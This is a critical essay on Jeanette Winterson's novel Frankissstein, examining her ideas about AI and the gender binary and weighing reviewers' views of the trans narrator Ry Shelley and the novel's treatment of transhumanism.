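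This is not entirely fair to Winterson, who told Marketplace that a machine only looks neutral and is "only as good as the stuff that's going in". But she was talking about biased data, and Keane's point would hold even if the data were perfect. Suppose a company offers an assistant with a choice of a male or female voice. Even if its answers are unbiased in both voices, every customer still has to pick a gender for it before starting.

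Keane also wants Winterson to say much more about corporate power. He finds her claim that "the evil is in our hearts" unconvincing because particular companies and governments decide what to build and who will benefit. He distrusts general talk of "humans" for the same reason. His criticism also applies to Winterson's best question, why "we" would gender a non-biological life-form, because most of her readers have no say in the matter. A product team chooses the default voice and may choose whatever sells. Winterson's 2019 attack on corporate greed shows that she knew this, but she has said far less about how to hold companies to account than about how to change the story.

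### What she has said since 2023

Winterson has continued to talk about AI, with more emphasis on who controls it. In December 2023 she told The Irish Times that she was less troubled by AI than by the "small, secretive group of people" in charge of it. She also rejected the binary between humans and machines, calling it a useless way of thinking for a species that will need to cooperate with AI, but she did not connect AI with gender in that interview.

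She had come closer in March of that year, in the Oxford conversation with Ash. If Christians still worried about boys kissing boys and girls kissing girls, she asked, what would they do "when you fall in love with your operating system?" It was a joke, but it contains a small version of her old hope, because rules about which sex a person may love hardly apply to a partner that is neither male nor female.

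*One Aladdin Two Lamps* (2025), which mixes memoir and polemic with retellings of the *One Thousand and One Nights*, covers both AI and gender. *Jeanette Winterson's thousand and one yawns* (Lawford, 2025) describes how Winterson turns the tale of the City of Brass, whose streets are full of corpses, into a story about AI, Big Tech and climate breakdown. Winterson compares Ada Lovelace and computing pioneer Alan Turing to the questing heroes of the tales. She also compares genies who shrink to fit into jars with women who starve themselves thin. Lawford thought *Frankissstein* felt "cutting-edge" but did not think the same of the ideas in this book. Woodward, in a review also titled *One Aladdin Two Lamps*, was more impressed, and reads the book as a defence of storytelling at a time when "tech bros" threaten everyone's future.

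Neither reviewer describes a new argument that AI could loosen the binary. The reviewer in the Daily Herald's *A groundbreaking writer finds a novel way to air her grievances* observes that for a writer "committed to the gender spectrum," Winterson "seems aggressively binary" when she attacks men. This is partly true, and it also applies to her writing about AI. She wants people to stop dividing the world into men and women, but her complaint that men build most of the machines depends on counting men and women.

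## What does the trans character Ry Shelley add, and does the portrayal work?

Winterson hopes that minds without bodies will loosen the gender binary. Ry Shelley, who narrates the modern half of *Frankissstein*, already lives outside it and doesn't want to give up their body. Ry is a doctor who has had chest surgery and takes testosterone, but has decided against genital surgery. "When I look in the mirror, I see someone I recognise," they say.

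Ry calls themself "hybrid" and adds "trans" only when a listener doesn't understand. John (2024), in *Future early*, notes that Ry's account changes with the audience. Ry says aloud, "I am now a man, although I was born a woman," but describes themself to the reader as "fully female" and "partly male", and as not belonging to the binary at all. John interprets the spoken version as a simplification for people who are not trans.

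That seems right, and it answers one complaint about the book. In *Trans is Hot Right Now*, Horvat objects that a trans man who had taken testosterone for years would be unlikely to say "when I was female", and that someone who did would more likely identify as non-binary, as Ry more or less does.

### Victor's "future-early"

Victor Stein finds all this thrilling. On their first night together he touches Ry "as though he was scanning" them, and reminds them of their conversation about a future in which people will choose their bodies. "Think of yourself as future-early," he says. He later explains that he is attracted to Ry because they "chose to intervene" in their own evolution and are "both exotic and real".

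"You love the idea of me," Ry replies. Privately, Ry wonders whether they are a character in Victor's story about where humanity is going. Ry also supplies Victor with body parts for his research, which gives them a more practical reason for suspicion. The Georgia Review's *on Frankissstein* describes Ry's worry that the whole relationship is "purely instrumental".

Victor talks about a world without labels, but he relies on them in his sexual relationship with Ry. He tells Ry that their anatomy is why they don't feel like a man to him, and this lets him keep thinking of himself as straight. *Future Imperfect* (Grigorovich, 2025) compares Ry's body to a palimpsest, a manuscript with a newer text written over an older one. Scholars once cared only about recovering the older text, and Victor similarly looks for a woman beneath the changes to Ry's body. He predicts the end of the binary but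 can't do without it in his own love affair, so new technology seems unlikely to get rid of it for everyone else.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Victor's comparison between being trans and wanting to be more than human isn't absurd, and John, who writes as a trans man, takes it seriously and examines it closely. He argues that it depends on three supposed similarities: hybridity, freedom from biological destiny, and the power to choose one's body.

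Hybridity is the loosest of them. Ry calls themself a hybrid, and Victor expects AI to dissolve the old categories. But Ry is both a woman and a man and needs both words to say so, while Victor wants to get rid of the words.

Ry and Victor also agree that biology is not destiny. Victor concludes that the self can leave the body behind and exist as data. Ry concludes nearly the opposite, since few people would have surgery to change a body they thought was unimportant to the self. "I am in the body that I prefer," Ry tells Victor, and they changed it "to get nearer to myself".

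The comparison is closer when it comes to choice. Ry did choose, with the help of modern medicine, and Victor would like everyone to have such choices. But Ry and Victor want different things from those choices. In John's reading, Ry has already had the "homecoming" that Victor hopes to reach by dissolving his body. Horvat adds that transhumanists usually have in mind improvements that could make anybody more capable. Testosterone and chest surgery helped Ry because Ry is trans, but they would not be an upgrade for most other people.

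Ry makes the comparison too, not just Victor. Ry belongs to a small group of trans medical professionals, some of them keen on transhumanism, and says the group can understand "the feeling that any-body is the wrong body". John calls this a bold claim, but some real people might accept it. Horvat mentions Martine Rothblatt, a trans transhumanist and author of *From Transgender to Transhuman* (2011), who ranks the mind as far above the body as Victor does. So a trans person may want Victor's future, but being trans doesn't commit anyone to it.

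Ry's best reply to Victor is that they enjoy having a body. Ploughshares' *Gender Euphoria in Frankissstein* uses "gender euphoria" for the joy people feel when their outward gender matches their sense of themselves, and argues that Victor has left it out of his plans. "We are our bodies," Ry insists, and asks of Victor's digital future, "what does it solve?" Victor often makes Ry feel like a child who can't manage abstract thinking, but Ry knows a joy in having a body that Victor doesn't understand.

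Victor's answer, in a passage quoted in Tor.com's review, is that people who have left the body can take on any shape, even an animal's or a plant's, and change it whenever they want. Ry could presumably have the same body back, but it would not have the same history. Ry says that their past "isn't subject to surgery", and Grigorovich emphasizes the scars that Victor traces with his finger, which record how Ry came to be at home in that body.

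Grigorovich also finds bodies without a history among Ron's sexbots. Ron says a lot of them "get their faces bashed in", and he sells spare parts. Once a doll is repaired, nothing about it reminds its owner of what he did. Ron's customers show how swapping bodies at will, which Victor makes sound like freedom, could also make violence easier to forget. Grigorovich concludes that transhumanism "can only fail marginalised bodies", a claim too broad for a novel about one transhumanist to establish.

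Winterson gives Ry the stronger argument, but in interviews she often sounds more like Victor. In May 2019 she told the Thomson Reuters Foundation, in an interview published in the Cyprus Mail as *No rush to change gender*, that she had made Ry trans to explore the idea of "a created self". She said that people could remake themselves with surgery and hormones, and that this was "a harbinger of what's to come", when humans would also make themselves faster and cleverer. Victor likewise calls Ry "a harbinger of the future". When *12 Bytes* came out, she told Cripps that she would love to upload her brain, leave behind "this body that's made of meat" and move into any other form she liked.

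John argues that the novel partly criticises Victor's way of looking at Ry. Winterson has Victor make the comparison, and his name should make readers wary because it recalls Frankenstein. She also echoes his ideas in the asylum scenes, where a patient who believes he is Victor Frankenstein begs to escape "this gross body". The novel does contain this criticism, but Winterson's interviews make it harder to believe that she rejects the comparison herself.

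### Is Ry the monster?

In an essay she performed in 1993 and published in 1994, the trans scholar Susan Stryker compared her surgically altered body to that of Frankenstein's creature and claimed the word "monster" for herself so that it would lose its power over her. She also applied the comparison to people who think their own bodies are natural, telling them, "You are as constructed as me" (Zigarovich, 2018, *The Trans Legacy of Frankenstein*).

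Frankenstein's creature has no modern double in *Frankissstein*. Horvat identifies Ry as the monster, because Ry's medically altered body fascinates and disturbs the other characters. But Ry never expresses anything like Stryker's rage, so Horvat thinks Winterson takes over the monster without the rage that made it worth reclaiming. John partly agrees, but points out that Ry is more independent of Victor than the creature is of Frankenstein. "He hasn't created me and so he feels uncertain," Ry says.

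The Georgia Review has a gentler explanation for the missing creature. Winterson had already told its story in her memoir *Why Be Happy When You Could Be Normal?* (2011), about an abandoned child who brought herself up largely on books. The review still calls the omission her riskiest choice, because readers love *Frankenstein* for the creature's speech to its maker.

Morgan M. Page was more worried about what the connection might imply. In a review for The Women's Review of Books, which Book Marks excerpts, Page asks whether Winterson means that trans people are the "progenitors" of the nightmares Victor represents, and finds few other ways to read it. Page accepts that some trans people draw strength from the monster but warns that for others the association "may be deadly". Page also calls the novel entertaining and Winterson a skilled writer.

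UnHerd's reviewer reads the book much as Page feared, and approves. The reviewer calls changing gender the "leaping off point" and says the novel suggests that people who take the desire to change a body to its limits are "heading for monumental disaster". Ry is an awkward example for this warning because they stopped after making the changes they wanted. They turned down another change and argue with Victor about the rest. The reviewer and Victor both see Ry as the first step towards leaving the human body behind, but Victor welcomes that prospect and the reviewer does not.

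### How the other characters treat Ry

Nearly every character in the modern story who isn't trans insults or questions Ry. Ron doubts that Ry is a real man, Claire condemns them for altering the body God gave them, and Polly D wants an interview because "Trans is hot right now". Late in the novel, a stranger sexually assaults Ry in a public toilet. Ry reflects that it isn't the first time and won't be the last, and the plot moves on.

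Some of this treatment serves a purpose. The people around Ry already know someone who isn't simply male or female, and most of them respond by trying to find out which Ry really is. If they do this to a human doctor, a genderless machine may not change their thinking much either.

Salon Futura's *FranKissStein* (2019) credits Winterson with showing the constant small insults that people like Ry face. The reviewer, who refers to trans women as "us", leaves non-binary readers to judge whether Ry is a good portrait but says "it isn't a bad portrait". The reviewer also corrects an outdated medical claim about trans women and calls Ry's relationship with Victor "deeply dysfunctional and exploitative". The review is warm largely because the reviewer is relieved that the book "could have been so much worse".

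Horvat is much less forgiving, and begins with Ry's name. Ry tells strangers that it is short for Mary, a birth name that many trans people would not reveal to a potentially hostile crowd. Winterson uses this to link Ry to Mary Shelley and to make a series of jokes. But the surname already links them, so the jokes seem a poor reason to have Ry keep inviting abuse.

Horvat also dislikes how much Winterson says about Ry's anatomy and the effects of testosterone. People who are not trans often ask about such things, and interviewers have pressed trans guests on them even after the guests objected, but Ry simply answers. In Horvat's view, making Ry a doctor doesn't help, because it strengthens an old association between being trans and medicine while leaving out the rest of a trans person's life. Readers learn almost nothing about Ry's family or friends.

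Donaldson, in *Monstrous Body Horror in Transition*, finds that Ry has no "real agency", and complains that Winterson follows Victor's "exotic and real" speech with sexual mechanics instead of Ry's response. This is a little unfair, since Ry does respond sharply with "You love the idea of me". But Ry doesn't act on it. For John, the trouble is that Ry stays, both with Victor and in every conversation about whether Ry is really a man.

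The assault is the hardest part to defend. Horvat observes that it neither develops Ry nor advances the plot, and that in the next scene Ry is having sexual thoughts about Victor. Winterson gives far more space and compassion to Mary Shelley's grief for her dead children. The scene also clashes with Ry's own statement that surgery can't remove the past. The assault is one of the worst things that happens to Ry in the novel, yet it leaves no visible mark, and they recover as completely as one of Ron's dolls after a repair.

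Many reviewers did not mention the assault. *Trans Characters Are In Vogue, But Where Are the Thinkpieces?*, an essay in Electric Literature, is mainly an attack on reviewers. Its writer had read that the novel was "light and comic" and full of "zany fun", and was shocked by what happens to Ry. "For whom is this fun?" the writer asks. One London newspaper discussed Ry's body at length, but in the tone of a zoologist describing "an abnormally developed frog". The reviewers who left out the assault may have been embarrassed or uninterested, but Winterson also made the scene easy to pass over by giving it so few consequences.

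The Ploughshares essay is much more positive about Ry. It notes that Ry's conflicts are always about whether other people accept them, and that Ry never loses confidence in their own gender. It also praises the portrayal of a trans character who takes pleasure in their body, after many stories about trans characters who hate theirs. This is compatible with most of what Horvat and Donaldson say. Winterson writes well about how Ry feels in their body, but much less well about Ry's life with other people.

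John gives the novel more credit than most of its critics do, but admits that the work often felt like an involuntary mission to apologise for the novel. John concludes that Winterson wrote Ry for readers who are not trans, which would explain why Ry spends so much of the book answering questions.

### What Winterson has said about trans people

Page wondered whether hostility to trans people in the British media had influenced Winterson. Winterson's own public statements are mixed. In early May 2019, just before the novel came out, she told Devers that there should be more than two genders and that she hated the "what's a real woman" conversation. But she also saw some validity in the argument that trans women have had the privilege of being men first, and wondered whether people would feel such a need to change gender in a more tolerant world.

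In the Thomson Reuters Foundation interview, which followed on 30 May, Winterson said she didn't want "kids to feel that they have to make a choice too early", and that adults who offer them hormones and counselling may forget that "no kids ever are comfortable". She knew the view was controversial. She also called trans children "the new victims on the block" for school bullies. John objects that Winterson's view of early choice treats medical help as risky and ordinary puberty as harmless, when puberty may harm a trans child.

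In September 2020 Winterson and more than 200 others signed an open letter supporting trans and non-binary people. *UK authors sign letter in support of trans people* (Savage, 2020) reports that the letter appeared days after 58 writers had condemned threats against J. K. Rowling over her views on trans rights. It did not mention Rowling, but said that "non-binary lives are valid, trans women are women, trans men are men".

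The interview and the letter are compatible, since a person can support trans people and still want children to wait before making medical decisions. Readers can learn little from either about Ry, an adult who made those decisions long ago and is glad of them. The letter came more than a year after the novel, so it is weak evidence of what Winterson intended when she wrote the book. The letter makes it less likely that she meant Ry as a warning against changing one's body, but it doesn't make Ry a more convincing character.

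Winterson's writing about Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* (1928) is more useful. The year before *Frankissstein*, she called it the first trans novel in English in an article excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Virginia Woolf's Orlando, the First Triumph of Trans Literature* (2018). She repeated the claim in her essay *Did Virginia Woolf write the first trans novel?* (2023), but added that Woolf "was refusing all labels here". Orlando, a young nobleman, wakes from a week's sleep as a woman, looks calmly in the mirror and goes to have a bath. Winterson describes the change as "Different sex. Same person."

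Like Orlando, Ry looks in the mirror and sees someone they recognise, so Winterson was probably also trying to write a character who changes sex and remains the same person. Woolf changed Orlando's sex during a magic sleep, and few readers would expect that transition to be realistic. Horvat, who admires both *Orlando* and *The PowerBook*, thinks Ry would have worked better if Winterson, like Woolf, had left out the hormones and surgery. Instead, Winterson gave Ry a medical history and a job in present-day Britain, which let trans readers compare the portrayal with their own lives.
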